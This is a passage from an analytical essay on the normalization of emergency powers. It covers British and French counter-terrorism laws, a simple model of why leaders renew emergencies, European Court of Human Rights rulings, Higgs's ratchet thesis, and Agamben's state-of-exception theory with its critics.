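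The permanent Terrorism Act 2000 came two years after the Good Friday Agreement had largely ended the conflict in Northern Ireland, the original reason for the powers. The new act also covered international terrorism, but it improved one safeguard. Ministers had previously been able to extend a suspect's detention themselves. When the European Court of Human Rights found this unlawful in 1988, Britain responded with a derogation and kept the power. Under the 2000 act, the police need a judge's approval to hold someone for more than 48 hours, which allowed Britain to withdraw the derogation.

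The powers kept growing after they became permanent. The limit on detention before charge rose from 7 days to 14 in 2003 and later to 28, according to the UK Parliament's *Reviewing counter terrorism legislation*. The 28-day limit, unlike the rest, needed regular renewal. In January 2011 a new government let it lapse, and the maximum returned to 14 days.

### Better safeguards, but no expiry date

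The case for moving emergency powers into ordinary law is that people have little protection against those powers during an emergency. A permanent statute can define who may be targeted, require a judge's approval and provide for appeals. Judges in Paris refused about 18% of the search requests they decided under SILT, whereas prefects had needed no permission during the emergency. If a government will use such powers for decades anyway, it is better to use them under those conditions. Israel's detention law shows that a power left in emergency law can still be used often.

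However, safeguards can weaken under pressure. After an Islamist murdered the schoolteacher Samuel Paty in October 2020, prefects made 272 search requests in about five weeks, more than in the previous three years combined. Braun-Pivet and colleagues noted that several of these requests targeted people who posed relatively little danger, some of them very young. The 242 earlier requests had led to eight terrorism investigations. By late November, none of the 272 had led to one, though some inquiries may have needed more time.

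The main drawback of the transfer is that the government no longer has to justify the power again by a set date. Before July 2021, the French government needed a vote to keep the four powers, but they now stay in force unless their opponents win a majority to remove them. Regular renewal is a limited safeguard, since Britain's parliament renewed the 1974 powers every year without ending them. But the 28-day limit did lapse because it was not renewed, and the government probably would not have found time so quickly for a bill to repeal it.

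Removing the expiry date may also end closer oversight of the powers. In France, parliament received copies of the orders made under SILT because it regarded the powers as exceptional. Braun-Pivet and colleagues discovered from these copies that prefects had set up about ten perimeters to protect a prefecture from "yellow vest" protesters, a use the law did not allow. They wanted parliament to keep receiving the orders, but acknowledged that the constitution might not permit this.

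### How to measure normalization

One way to measure normalization is to compare how often officials used a power before, during and after the emergency. Before November 2015, French ordinary law contained none of the four powers in this form. The table gives yearly averages for the periods during and after the emergency, calculated from figures by the Assemblée nationale and by Braun-Pivet and colleagues. The emergency-period figure for searches covers only the months up to June 2017.

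| Power | During the emergency | First three years of SILT |
|---|---|---|
| Home searches | about 2,800 | about 65 |
| House arrests or MICAS orders | about 230 | about 100 |
| Places of worship closed | about 10 | about 3 |
| Security zones or perimeters | about 30 | about 200 |

Officials used three of the four powers much less under the law than during the emergency, which supports the law's defenders. Compared with the years before 2015, however, use of all four rose from zero. The argument therefore depends largely on the starting point, and comparison with the emergency favors the law because officials used the powers so heavily in its first months. Only 40 house arrests were in force when the emergency ended, while three years later 66 people were under a MICAS, the measure that replaced house arrest.

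Security perimeters became far more common after the emergency ended, even though the pandemic had stopped most public events by the third year. Prefects used them for Christmas markets, the Tour de France and about thirty rugby matches in Toulon. A bag search at a stadium is a small intrusion, and only one person challenged a perimeter in court in three years. This is the mildest form of normalization, in which the public accepts an emergency measure as a routine part of attending events.

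A power can be used less often and still spread to new targets, so a count of its uses should be read alongside the share unrelated to the original danger. For the perimeters, that share was small, perhaps a dozen of the first 603. For the MICAS orders, it must have risen sharply in October 2026, when the ministry issued dozens against protesters in a few weeks.

Both measures can miss other powers used for the same purpose. Braun-Pivet and colleagues found that officials could also close a mosque by enforcing building safety rules or having its lease ended, and they had no figures for such closures. A recent law on the Olympic Games lets prefects ban anyone they consider a serious threat to public safety from a particular place, even without a link to terrorism. According to La Quadrature du Net, officials used these bans alongside the MICAS orders to keep people away from the protests of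 autumn 2026. If the courts continue to annul the MICAS orders, the ministry could rely on the bans instead, and a count of MICAS orders alone would then make normalization appear to decline.

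## Why those who could end an emergency seldom do

An American president can end a national emergency by signing an order, the Knesset can revoke Israel's with a single vote, and France's parliament could have let its anti-terrorism powers lapse in July 2021. Such decisions are rare partly because emergencies renew by default and other laws depend on them, but emergencies also persist where there is no legal obstacle to ending them. If an attack follows, voters may blame the leader who ended the emergency. It is also hard to prove that the danger has passed, and judges usually leave that question to the government.

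### Blame for the next attack

A simple model shows why a leader might renew an emergency that the country would be better off without. Let *p* be the amount by which ending the emergency raises the chance of an attack in the coming year. Let *B* be the blame the leader would suffer if the attack came, and *c* the leader's own cost of renewing, such as bad press or a difficult vote. A leader who thinks only of political survival will end the emergency only if

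*p* × *B* < *c*.

Society has different things at stake. An attack would do harm *H*, and another year of emergency powers costs *S*, which includes the liberty of people held or searched without good reason. Society gains from ending the emergency if

*p* × *H* < *S*.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that *p* is 1%, *H* is 1,000, *S* is 20, *B* is 500 and *c* is 1. Ending the emergency would cause society an expected harm of 10 but save it 20, a net gain of 10. The leader would face 5 units of expected blame and save only 1, so the leader renews the emergency.

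In this example, society should end the emergency whenever the added risk is below *S*/*H*, or 2%, but the leader will end it only when the added risk is below *c*/*B*, or 0.2%. When the risk is between those figures, the leader keeps an emergency that does more harm than good, despite being honest and judging the danger correctly.

Blame can be useful because it makes leaders take attacks seriously. In the example, *B* is half of *H*, so if *c* were also half of *S*, or 10, the leader would use the same 2% threshold as society. The distortion arises because an attack would bring the leader heavy blame, while the emergency mostly harms other people.

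Gross explains why the loss of liberty under emergency powers matters so little politically. People tend to think emergency powers are aimed at outsiders, so they weigh their own security against someone else's liberty. The people affected are often few, and the foreigners among them usually cannot vote the government out.

Britain was an unusually clear example in 2004, when it was holding foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. An official review had reported that nearly half of the people of interest to the authorities over international terrorism were British. According to the European Court of Human Rights' 2009 judgment in *Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom*, the government replied that detaining British citizens in the same way would be "a very grave step" and hard to justify. The government feared that doing so would damage community relations and lose public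 support. Detention harms a foreigner as much as a citizen, so *S* per detainee was the same in both cases, but the government expected a much higher *c* for citizens.

Hindsight makes *B* larger. After an attack, people tend to believe that the danger had been obvious and conclude that the government did too little. Gross adds that security officials, whose reputations depend on stopping attacks, may say that restrictions hampered them and accuse others of being soft on terrorism. A leader who renews an emergency unnecessarily faces no comparable blame, because nobody can show that there would have been no attack without it.

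Fear can also distort the estimate of *p*. Gross cites Dick Cheney, the American vice-president from 2001 to 2009, who said that a 1% chance of Pakistani scientists helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon had to be treated as a certainty in deciding how to respond. A 1% chance of a nuclear attack justifies serious precautions, but treating it as certain multiplies the expected harm by 100. No emergency would ever end under this rule, because the expected harm in the example above would rise from 10 to 1,000.

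In *Emergencies and Political Change*, the American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule (2004) reply that fear is just as likely to make people notice dangers they had been ignoring. They may be right about the first weeks of a crisis, when a government has often underestimated the threat. But the blame model does not depend on exaggeration, because a leader who knows that *p* is exactly 1% still renews the emergency.

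The model does suggest that a leader will end an emergency when *c* is high. In Egypt in 2012, the protest movement that had brought down Mubarak made *c* very high. It may also be high for a new government that campaigned against its predecessor's powers. Britain's 28-day limit on detention before charge lapsed in January 2011, eight months after a change of government, and Biden ended Trump's border emergency on his first day in office.

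### What quiet years can show

Even a leader who did not fear blame would need to know whether the danger had passed. A year without attacks might mean that the enemy has given up, or that the emergency powers are working.

How much a quiet year shows depends on how likely it would be if the threat were still live. Suppose that the odds are even at the start. If the threat has gone, every year is quiet. If it is live, 90% of years are quiet under emergency powers and 50% are quiet without them. Again the numbers are only an illustration. Writing *q* for the chance that a live threat stays quiet for a year, the probability that it is still live after three quiet years is

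*q*³ / (1 + *q*³).

The estimate is about 42% with the powers in force (*q* = 0.9) and about 11% without them (*q* = 0.5). Under the powers, it would take about twenty quiet years to fall to 11%. Keeping the powers therefore delays the evidence that would justify dropping them. A single attack also proves that the threat is live and restarts the count of quiet years.

Ending the powers to find out is dangerous, however. At even odds, it would raise the chance of an attack in the first year from 5% to 25%, far more than the 2% of added risk that society could accept in the blame model. If the two examples are combined and each year's decision is taken on its own, society should keep the powers until it has had 28 quiet years, so an emergency lasting a generation could be reasonable on these assumptions. Blame would lead the leader to keep them for another 23 years, until there had been 51.

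These periods are this long only if the powers are assumed to be very effective. If a live threat instead stayed quiet in 60% of years with the powers and 50% without them, society should end the emergency after three quiet years, and the leader would end it after eight. Evidence about how well the powers work therefore matters more than a count of quiet years. France provides some evidence of this kind, though it is incomplete: only a small share of its early emergency searches led to terrorism cases.

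Governments hold most of this evidence and keep much of it secret. When foreign detainees in Britain challenged their detention in 2002, a special tribunal examined some of the material in closed session and said it confirmed that an emergency existed. The detainees could not see this material, though they had security-cleared lawyers, called special advocates, to argue for them in those sessions. Gross argues that this imbalance of information leads legislators, judges and the public to defer to security officials. Deference may be sensible when the officials know more, but they also belong to the organisations that use the powers and would be blamed for an attack.

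Some threats give almost no sign of having ended. Lord Hope, one of the judges who heard the detainees' final appeal in Britain in 2004, observed that terrorist attacks were likely to come without warning, so it might never be possible to say that one was imminent. He still accepted that an emergency existed. His reasoning is fair for a government that has to prepare for an attack, but it also means that the absence of specific signs of an attack will never show that the threat is over.

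### How European courts treat a long emergency

Courts could in principle break this deadlock, since judges can demand evidence and, in most countries, do not face re-election. The European Court of Human Rights has decided cases about emergencies since 1961 under Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which sets much the same conditions for derogation as Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

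*Lawless v. Ireland* (1961) concerned a suspected member of the Irish Republican Army whom Ireland had held without trial for five months in 1957. The European Court of Human Rights defined a public emergency as an exceptional crisis that affects the whole population and threatens the organised life of the community. It accepted that Ireland faced such a crisis and upheld the detention. In *Ireland v. the United Kingdom* (1978), it added that national authorities are better placed than international judges to decide whether an emergency exists and how to respond, because they are in direct contact with events. It therefore allows them a wide "margin of appreciation", or latitude to judge for themselves.

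Britain relied on that latitude in Northern Ireland. It had withdrawn an earlier derogation in August 1984 but lodged another on 23 December 1988, less than a month after the court ruled against detention extended by ministers alone. In early January 1989 the police used the same power to hold Brannigan for more than six days and McBride for more than four. Both men argued that Britain had derogated only to get around the ruling, since nothing else had changed.

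The European Court of Human Rights rejected the argument in *Brannigan and McBride v. the United Kingdom* (1993). The judges declined to compare the violence of 1988 with that of 1984, when Britain had managed without a derogation, because the decision to withdraw one was in principle a matter for the state. Successive governments had considered the detention power necessary since 1974, and the judges treated this as a sign that the derogation was a genuine response to a continuing emergency. The same history could also have suggested that Britain had had plenty of time to find an alternative.

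Three human rights organisations proposed that the margin of appreciation should become narrower the more permanent an emergency becomes. This was a good proposal, because the court justified its deference by the authorities' contact with "the pressing needs of the moment", and that reason is much weaker fifteen years into an emergency than in its first week. The judges agreed that duration was relevant but kept the margin wide. One judge objected to such a wide margin in a separate opinion reproduced by Lexploria, a legal research service.

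The next major case began after the September 11 attacks. In late 2001, Britain's parliament passed a law in two weeks that let the home secretary detain foreign terrorism suspects who could not be deported, usually because they risked torture at home. The law would expire after fifteen months unless parliament renewed it, and then needed renewal every year. The government detained sixteen people under it, some of them in Belmarsh, the London prison the case is named after.

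In December 2004 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held by eight votes to one that an emergency existed, though two of the eight had considerable hesitation. Most of the judges considered this an essentially political judgment that courts were poorly equipped to review, according to the Law Gazette's *The incompatibility of indefinite detention*. Lord Hoffmann, dissenting, accepted that terrorists might kill many people but denied that they could destroy the country's institutions. He said the real threat to the life of the nation came "not from terrorism but from laws such as these".

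The majority was much less deferential about the detention itself. The law did not cover British suspects, although the evidence showed that they were part of the threat. It let foreign suspects leave for another country and keep planning attacks from there, and two did leave, for Morocco and France. It could also be applied to supporters of groups that were not part of the emergency Britain had declared. The majority concluded that the scheme was disproportionate and discriminatory. The judges could find these faults without knowing how likely an attack was, because they only had to compare the law with the government's own account of the danger.

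The ruling did not free anyone immediately. Under Britain's Human Rights Act, judges can declare a statute incompatible with the convention, but the statute remains valid until parliament changes it. Most of the remaining detainees stayed in custody until March 2005, when the law was due for renewal and the government chose not to seek it. The sunset clause and the judgment reinforced each other, because to keep the law for another year the government would have had to ask parliament to renew a power that the country's highest court had just condemned. The government replaced detention with control orders, which restricted suspects' movements and contacts and could also apply to British citizens.

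In July 2005, four months after the releases, suicide bombers killed 52 people in London. Most of the bombers were British citizens, whom the detention power had never covered, but the timing could easily make ending detention look like a mistake.

Eleven of the former detainees took their case to the European Court of Human Rights and argued, among other things, that the emergency was invalid because it was not temporary. In 2009 the court ruled that it had never explicitly required an emergency to be temporary, and that the Northern Ireland cases showed one could last for many years, though its length might affect whether a measure was proportionate. The court found it "striking" that no other state party to the convention had derogated over al-Qaeda, but accepted Britain's assessment that there was an emergency. It agreed with the House of Lords, however, that the detention was disproportionate.

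The European Court of Human Rights' public materials have not always made clear its position on how long a derogation may last. The factsheet *Derogation in time of emergency* (2022) describes derogation as temporary. The more detailed *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023) repeats that the case law does not explicitly require derogation to be temporary.

The Strasbourg bodies have occasionally found that no emergency existed. In 1969 the European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined cases before they reached the court, found that no emergency had justified the derogation by the Greek colonels who had seized power two years earlier. In *Dareskizb Ltd v. Armenia* (2021), the court held that Armenia had not shown that post-election protests in its capital, Yerevan, threatened the life of the nation. According to the guide, nobody disputed that there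 was an emergency in the Northern Irish and Turkish cases, so they are weaker evidence of deference than they first appear. But the Greek and Armenian rulings concerned whether there had been an emergency in the first place, not whether a real one had since ended.

Court review of individual measures still protects people, and it freed the Belmarsh detainees. But the government can lose one power and keep the emergency, as happened with Trump's tariffs, and Israel's judges upheld a declaration while criticising the laws that depended on it. A court that declared an emergency over would also have less information than the government and would share the blame for a later attack. Gross argues that even the review of measures has weakened since 2001, as courts more readily accept governments' references to terrorism. The Belmarsh rulings are significant exceptions, though the law was unusually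 easy to criticise because it singled out foreigners.

### Whether crises leave governments permanently stronger

The American economic historian Robert Higgs argued more broadly in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a study of the two world wars and the Great Depression, that government works like a ratchet, growing in each crisis and never shrinking all the way back. Coyne explains in *The Legacy of Robert Higgs* that budgets and staff numbers measure this growth poorly, because a small agency can have very wide powers. Higgs was therefore interested in the scope of government as well as its size.

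Higgs (2009), in *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, divides the growth of government through a crisis into five phases: normality, expansion, maturity, retrenchment and a new normality. In ordinary times, organised opponents can block most ambitious proposals. In a crisis, a frightened public demands government action, and officials and interest groups bring out plans they already had. Higgs's example is the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which consisted mostly of powers the Justice Department had long wanted. When the crisis ends, the government gives up some of what it gained, but some agencies, laws and court precedents remain, and the public has become used to a larger state.

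Higgs compares the level of government after a crisis with the level it would have reached had it kept growing at its earlier pace. A government that is larger after a war than before it does not by itself prove a ratchet, because it might have grown in peacetime too. This makes the claim more careful than it sounds but also harder to test, since nobody can observe how government would have grown without the crisis. In Higgs's account, the ratchet also depends on a widespread belief that government should be the first to solve social and economic problems, so it may not occur in every society.

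Civil libertarians make a related argument that each emergency weakens constitutional protections and that these never fully recover. Ackerman (2004) warned that even four or five attacks on the scale of September 11 over fifty years would devastate civil liberties by 2050 if each led to new repressive laws.

Posner and Vermeule (2003) set out to refute this version of the ratchet theory in *Accommodating Emergencies*. They defended the view that constitutional limits should relax during an emergency so that the executive can act forcefully. They argued that the ratchet theory has no mechanism that would let executive power rise but keep it from falling. They also found it implausible that people would agree to constitutional changes in a crisis without foreseeing that the changes would last. They attributed the long growth of executive power to technology and population, and pointed out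 that individual rights have expanded over the same period.

The argument about long-term trends is a serious problem for any sweeping ratchet theory. For instance, Americans had stronger legal protection for free speech in 2003 than during the First World War, despite the many emergencies in between. Posner and Vermeule are also right that counting new powers proves little unless one also counts new rights.

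Their objection about the mechanism is less convincing when applied to particular emergency powers. A leader risks more blame for ending an emergency than for renewing it, and it is hard to tell from quiet years under the powers whether they are still needed. Ending an emergency is also legally harder when other laws depend on it or when it renews by default. None of this requires people to be irrational. A voter may expect a detention power to last for decades and still support it if the people it affects are foreigners.

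Higgs gives a more historical answer in the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, where he emphasises path dependence, the way earlier decisions change the choices available later. He quotes the nineteenth-century sociologist William Graham Sumner, who wrote that a society cannot simply drop an experiment once it has begun, because the experiment becomes part of its life. Police, for example, build working routines around temporary powers. But path dependence can also limit exceptional powers, since a court ruling or a new right can become hard to undo too.

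Mark Tushnet, another American legal scholar, responded to Posner and Vermeule in a 2004 article. According to their reply, he argued that emergencies provide new information about dangers but also loosen political constraints, so leaders can pass policies they had wanted all along. Posner and Vermeule agreed, but said the results are often good. They credited the Civil War with the emancipation of American slaves, the Depression with social security, and the world wars with drawing women into politics and paid work.

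These examples are important, but they don't work well as an argument against the ratchet. Emancipation and social security long outlasted the crises that produced them, which supports Higgs's claim that crises leave permanent changes. The disagreement is then mostly about whether those changes are good. Emancipation also became permanent through a constitutional amendment, and Congress passed social security as a lasting programme. Neither depended on a promise that it would be temporary, whereas Britain's detention powers of 1974 and France's measures of 2015 did.

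Governments do sometimes give up emergency powers, so a strict version of the ratchet is wrong. The United States ended most of the powers based on its four old emergencies in 1978, after Congress had legislated against them. Britain stopped detaining foreign suspects without trial in 2005, when the detention law was about to expire and the government faced a ruling against it. In both cases, somebody outside the executive had made the powers harder to keep. Showing how often governments give up such powers would take a statistical comparison across countries.

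## Agamben's thesis that the exception has become the rule

Higgs's ratchet describes governments that keep part of what they gain in each crisis. Giorgio Agamben went further, arguing that Western governments, including democracies, now use the state of exception as an ordinary way of ruling, and that Western law contained this possibility from the start. He drew mainly on two German writers, the conservative jurist Carl Schmitt and the Marxist critic Walter Benjamin.

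### Schmitt on who decides

Schmitt's *Political Theology* (1922) begins, in George Schwab's translation, "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." Legislators write general rules for situations they can foresee, but nobody can list in advance everything an extreme danger might require. A constitution can therefore do little more than name the person who will act. Schmitt concluded that if no one can check that person's decisions, that person is the sovereign, even if the constitution gives the title to the people.

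Schmitt added that rules work only in normal conditions, so somebody has to restore order before courts and statutes can function. The sovereign also decides when normal conditions have returned. This matters for permanent emergencies because the person who benefits from the exception decides when to end it.

Schmitt, who joined the Nazi Party in 1933, used the word "exception" narrowly. He wrote that many police measures and emergency decrees are not exceptions, because a true exception involves unlimited authority and the suspension of the whole existing order. Liberal constitutions try to prevent this with time limits, mutual controls and lists of permitted powers. Schmitt thought these limits made the question of sovereignty less pressing but could not remove it.

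### Benjamin on emergency as the rule

Benjamin (1940) wrote *On the Concept of History* as a refugee in France, months before he died fleeing the Nazis. In the eighth thesis, he said that the oppressed know from their own past that the "emergency situation" they live in "is the rule". He was criticising opponents of fascism who believed in steady progress and were astonished that such things were "still" possible in the twentieth century. He thought they fought fascism badly because they saw it as a departure from the normal course of history. He called for a "real state of emergency", which readers usually take to mean a revolution.

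Agamben used Benjamin's sentence against Schmitt. Schmitt had justified the exception as a temporary suspension that makes the law applicable again. If the suspension never ends, the justification fails. Agamben's main example is the decree of 28 February 1933 that suspended the civil liberties in Germany's Weimar constitution. The Nazis never revoked it, so in legal terms all twelve years of their rule were a state of exception.

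### The argument in four steps

Agamben developed his argument in two books. Agamben (1995), in *Homo Sacer*, set out the philosophical claims about life and sovereignty, and Agamben (2003), in *State of Exception*, added the legal theory and the history. Together they make four claims:

1. The exception lies neither inside nor outside the law. A government that suspends the constitution stops obeying it, yet claims a legal right to do so. Schmitt had likewise placed the sovereign outside the normal legal order while insisting that he still belonged to it.
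2. Officials' commands acquire the force of law without being law. Lawyers traditionally used the phrase "force of law" for government decrees that bind people as statutes do. In an exception the statutes remain valid but nobody applies them, while decrees and orders take their place. Agamben's extreme example is the claim, repeated by the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann, that Hitler's words had the force of law.
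3. The exception can reduce people to "bare life". Greek had one word, *zoē*, for the fact of being alive and another, *bios*, for a way of life, such as that of a citizen. Early Roman law also recognised the *homo sacer*, a man whom anyone could kill without committing murder but whom nobody could sacrifice in a religious rite. The law still applied to him, but only by leaving him exposed to death. Agamben finds the same position in the modern concentration camp.
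4. Since the First World War, the exception has become a normal technique of government. France was under a state of siege from August 1914 to October 1919, and its later governments asked for similar decree powers to deal with economic trouble. In 1935 Pierre Laval's government issued more than 500 decrees to avoid devaluing the franc.

Agamben concluded that once rule and exception merge, the political system becomes an "apparatus of death". His own examples do not establish this. Neutral Switzerland, for instance, remained a democracy after giving its government unlimited powers in August 1914, which Agamben (2005) describes as vaguer than those of countries at war.

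### The Roman iustitium

Agamben thought the Roman dictatorship was the wrong model for emergency powers and proposed the *iustitium* instead. The word is formed like "solstice" and means a standstill of the law. When the senate believed the republic was in danger, it issued a decree calling on the consuls to protect the state by any means necessary. It could also declare a *tumultus*, a state of alarm, and a *iustitium* might follow.

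Historians usually translate *iustitium* as a suspension of legal business, a translation Agamben considered too weak. He cited Cicero, who asked the senate to proclaim a *iustitium* as Mark Antony's army approached Rome. Closing the courts would hardly have helped against him, so Agamben inferred that Cicero wanted to remove the legal limits on magistrates, above all the ban on executing citizens without a judgment by the people. A *iustitium* created no new office and granted no new powers. On this reading, a magistrate who killed someone during it was neither carrying out the law nor breaking it.

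The example makes Agamben's first two claims easier to grasp, but it fits Roman politics badly. In 121 BC the consul Lucius Opimius, acting on such a senate decree, had supporters of the reformer Gaius Gracchus killed. He later stood trial for the killings and was acquitted. Cicero went into exile in 58 BC for executing citizens without trial five years earlier. Romans evidently disagreed about whether an emergency excused these killings, but they argued about it as a question of law.

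### The American order of November 2001

Agamben's main contemporary example is the military order that President George W. Bush issued on 13 November 2001. It authorised the detention of foreigners suspected of terrorism and their trial by military commissions. *How I learned to stop worrying and use the legal argument* (Brännström, 2008), a critique of Agamben, notes that the order placed no limit on how long detainees could wait for trial and denied them any remedy in an American court, a foreign court or an international tribunal. In January 2002 the military began taking prisoners to its base at Guantánamo Bay in Cuba, where the government believed that American judges had no jurisdiction.

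Agamben contrasted the order with the USA PATRIOT Act, passed a few weeks earlier. That law let the attorney general detain a foreigner who might endanger national security, but required the government to charge or expel the person within seven days. He argued that captured Taliban fighters had no legal status under the order. They were not prisoners of war under the Geneva Conventions and no one had charged them with a crime, so they were "detainees".

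This was a reasonable description of Guantánamo in 2003, but it was out of date by June 2004, when the Supreme Court held in *Rasul v. Bush* that detainees could challenge their detention in federal court. Congress restricted that right in 2005 and again in 2006, and the Court restored it in *Boumediene v. Bush* in 2008. But the United States was still holding fifteen men at the base in January 2025.

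### A historical claim and a conceptual one

Agamben makes a historical claim, that exceptional government has become routine, and a conceptual claim, that law has always depended on the possibility of its own suspension. The two claims are in some tension, because if the exception was always there, it is unclear what changed in 1914. Agamben answers that the exception used to have boundaries in time and place, and that these have blurred.

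Evidence that governments used exceptional powers for a growing share of their work and kept them after the danger had passed would support the historical claim, while evidence that most emergencies ended and governments gave up the powers would weaken it. Agamben offers striking cases but does not count how often either happened. Several of his French cases are also weaker than they look. The financial powers that parliament granted in 1924 expired after four months. In June 1937 parliament refused similar powers to Léon Blum, which shows that it had not been suspended, though it granted them to his successor within weeks.

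Agamben's thesis is also hard to disprove. France's president can take exceptional powers under Article 16 of the constitution, but none has done so since Charles de Gaulle in 1961. Agamben did not count this as evidence against his thesis, because he argued that Western democracies had stopped declaring exceptions when security became their normal method of government. If declaring an emergency and not declaring one both support the thesis, no record of declarations could refute it.

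Counting emergencies cannot settle Agamben's conceptual claim. The weak version, that legal systems provide for emergency powers, is true of nearly all national constitutions. Agamben needs the much stronger version, that law depends on a space where no law applies. Evidence for it would be a power that every legal system needs and no court could ever review. A country that got through a grave crisis with its courts still able to overrule the government would be evidence against it.

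The national cases fit Agamben's thesis unevenly. Egypt fits well because its governments used emergency powers for everyday policing, and when the Interior Ministry ignored orders to release detainees, they had legal rights that nobody enforced. American sanctions renewals fit poorly because they rest on a detailed statute, and courts have struck down measures that exceeded it. Israel's emergency has lasted longer than Egypt's, but it operates through a dense body of statutes and orders rather than the legal void Agamben would expect.

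### Neocleous: there was no normality to lose

The British political theorist Mark Neocleous (2006), in *The State of Emergency, Capitalism and the Rule of Law*, objected that Agamben and his followers wrote as if the war on terror had ended a period of normal legality. He could find no such period. Britain used its Emergency Powers Act of 1920 against strikes by miners, dockers, railway workers and seamen. Officials proclaimed 29 emergencies in British dependent territories between 1946 and 1960. During the Kenyan emergency, the authorities made Kikuyu people work unpaid for ninety days a year. By one count, the United States in 1939 was in its thirty-ninth emergency in six years.

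Neocleous also rejected the idea that emergencies suspend the law. Parliaments pass emergency statutes, government lawyers defend them and judges usually uphold them, so emergency powers come from within the rule of law. He therefore thought it naive to demand a return to legality. In his view emergency powers have mainly served to control workers and colonised peoples, and he read Benjamin the same way. People who quote Benjamin's eighth thesis when discussing the war on terror tend to leave out that, in the thesis, the "tradition of the oppressed" teaches that the exception is the rule.

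This objection is strong against any claim that the exception became permanent in 2001, but weaker against Agamben, who traced the state of siege to the French Revolution and its normal use to 1914.

The best reply to Neocleous is that frequent emergencies are not the same as a continuous one. His own list of British strikes has gaps, including one from 1955 to 1966. Northern Ireland supports him better, because its Special Powers Act of 1922 was meant to last a year but was renewed until parliament made it permanent. But even where emergencies are common, their end can matter greatly to the people affected. When Egypt's ended in 2012, far fewer people were in detention under it than two years earlier. It is hard to explain why that was an improvement using a theory that does not distinguish normal from emergency rule.

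### Hussain and others: too much law

The historian Nasser Hussain agreed that emergency measures had become lasting, but denied that they amounted to an absence of law. In *The Jurisprudence of Emergency*, he studied British India, where the colonial government claimed to rule by law while insisting on the powers of a conqueror. In later work on Guantánamo, he described "hyperlegality", a build-up of overlapping rules, categories and procedures. An introduction to his essays in the Boston Review concludes that more laws will not solve a problem that laws created.

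Colonial emergency law has also lasted. According to *The Age of Emergency*, a history of British imperial legislation, Egyptian courts still lengthen protesters' sentences under a law first passed to suppress resistance to the British during the First World War.

*Guantánamo Bay and the Annihilation of the Exception* (Johns, 2005) likewise denied that law had broken down or withdrawn at the base. The record supports this. After *Rasul*, the Defense Department set up tribunals to decide whether each prisoner was an "enemy combatant", alongside the military commissions and a yearly review. Even habeas corpus, the procedure for challenging detention before a judge, may have helped to normalize emergencies, because a court that gains the power to review a detention can also approve it. *Habeas and the Accumulation of Judicial Power* (Vladeck, 2021) credits Hussain with seeing early that habeas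 had helped to normalize emergencies and had historically increased the power of judges more than it protected individuals.

A defender of Agamben can answer that his thesis allows for plenty of rules, since "force of law without law" describes a place full of binding orders. On this reading, the test is whether prisoners can use any of the rules against the people holding them, and until June 2004 those at Guantánamo could not. MERIP's *The Guantanamo Black Hole* (2004) points to a gap in the Geneva Conventions. A captive whose status is in doubt has the right to a tribunal, but according to a leading Red Cross text, it is unclear who may raise the doubt, and all the text's examples involve captors questioning their own decisions.

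That reply works for the early years but not the later ones. Brännström argues that legal action proved one of the best ways to oppose the detentions, whereas Agamben urged people to look beyond law altogether. The lawsuits forced the government to explain itself and won detainees access to judges. They were slow to succeed, and within days of the 2005 restrictions the government asked courts to dismiss some 160 cases, but Agamben offered the prisoners no better alternative.

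### Honig: other people decide too

The American political theorist Bonnie Honig argued in *Emergency Politics* (2009) that the fascination with a single sovereign decision makes everyone else look like a spectator. Officials use discretion whenever they apply a rule, in normal times and in emergencies. Sovereign power is therefore spread among many people, some of whom can resist.

Her main example is Louis Post, an official at the US Department of Labor in 1920. The Justice Department had arrested thousands of foreign-born radicals and wanted to deport them. Post, who had the final say on deportations for a time, cancelled most of the warrants he reviewed, often because officials had denied people a lawyer or used illegally seized evidence. Some members of Congress tried to impeach him and failed. Post protected people by using technicalities and his own discretion, the same tools officials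 use to expand emergency powers.

Agamben could reply that the example proves his point, since these immigrants' fate depended on the official in charge, and another official might have deported most of them. This is a fair warning against relying on good officials. Yet Agamben's theory does not explain when officials or citizens will resist, and emergencies sometimes end because they do. Egypt's state of emergency lapsed in 2012 after a protest movement had made renewing it politically dangerous.

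### Dyzenhaus: law can govern an emergency

Some legal scholars reject the premise, shared by Agamben and Schmitt, that law cannot control a true emergency. In *The Constitution of Law*, David Dyzenhaus argued that governments, legislatures and judges can work together to keep emergency measures lawful. In his view, lawfulness requires fairness, reasons and a real chance to challenge a decision, not just a statute authorising whatever the government wants. He saw promise in new institutions such as the British tribunal that examined secret evidence against foreign terrorism suspects.

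Dyzenhaus distinguished legal black holes, where a government acts without any legal limits, from grey holes, where limits exist but are too weak to restrain it. He considered grey holes the greater danger, because they make arbitrary power look lawful. Judges can create a grey hole by ruling that the law requires them to defer to the government, even if they don't declare the question beyond their power to review.

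Oren Gross and Mark Tushnet have defended a different arrangement, the "extra-legal measures model", which Poole (2008) examines. In Gross's version, officials who believe they must break the law in a crisis do so openly, and the public later decides whether to punish or excuse them. This keeps emergency powers out of the statute book, where they might become permanent, but it relies on a frightened public to judge officials who claim to have protected it.

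Adrian Vermeule, a follower of Schmitt rather than Agamben, made the best reply to Dyzenhaus in 2009. He argued that grey holes are unavoidable because legislators cannot foresee every crisis and judges will not risk blocking a government during one. Israel's thirteen-year case partly supports this, since the judges criticised the laws that depended on the emergency but left the emergency in place. In the Belmarsh case, however, Britain's highest court condemned indefinite detention while the government still considered the threat severe, and parliament let the power lapse. Belmarsh refutes the claim that law can never restrain an emergency, but it does not show that law usually does.

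### The dispute over Covid-19

Agamben applied his theory to the pandemic almost as soon as it reached Italy. On 26 February 2020, after the government sealed off eleven northern towns, he published an article in the newspaper *il manifesto* calling the emergency unjustified. He cited a statement by Italy's National Research Council that most infections caused only mild or moderate symptoms. He wrote that now that terrorism was exhausted as a reason for exceptional measures, "the invention of an epidemic" offered an ideal pretext for extending them.

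The French philosopher Jean-Luc Nancy, an old friend of Agamben's, replied the next day. He pointed out that the new virus appeared far deadlier than flu and that no vaccine existed. He agreed that exceptions were becoming the rule, but blamed the dense connections of modern life, such as travel and trade. He thought governments were merely carrying out what these connections required. Nancy added that Agamben had once advised him against a heart transplant, and that he would probably have died if he had listened.

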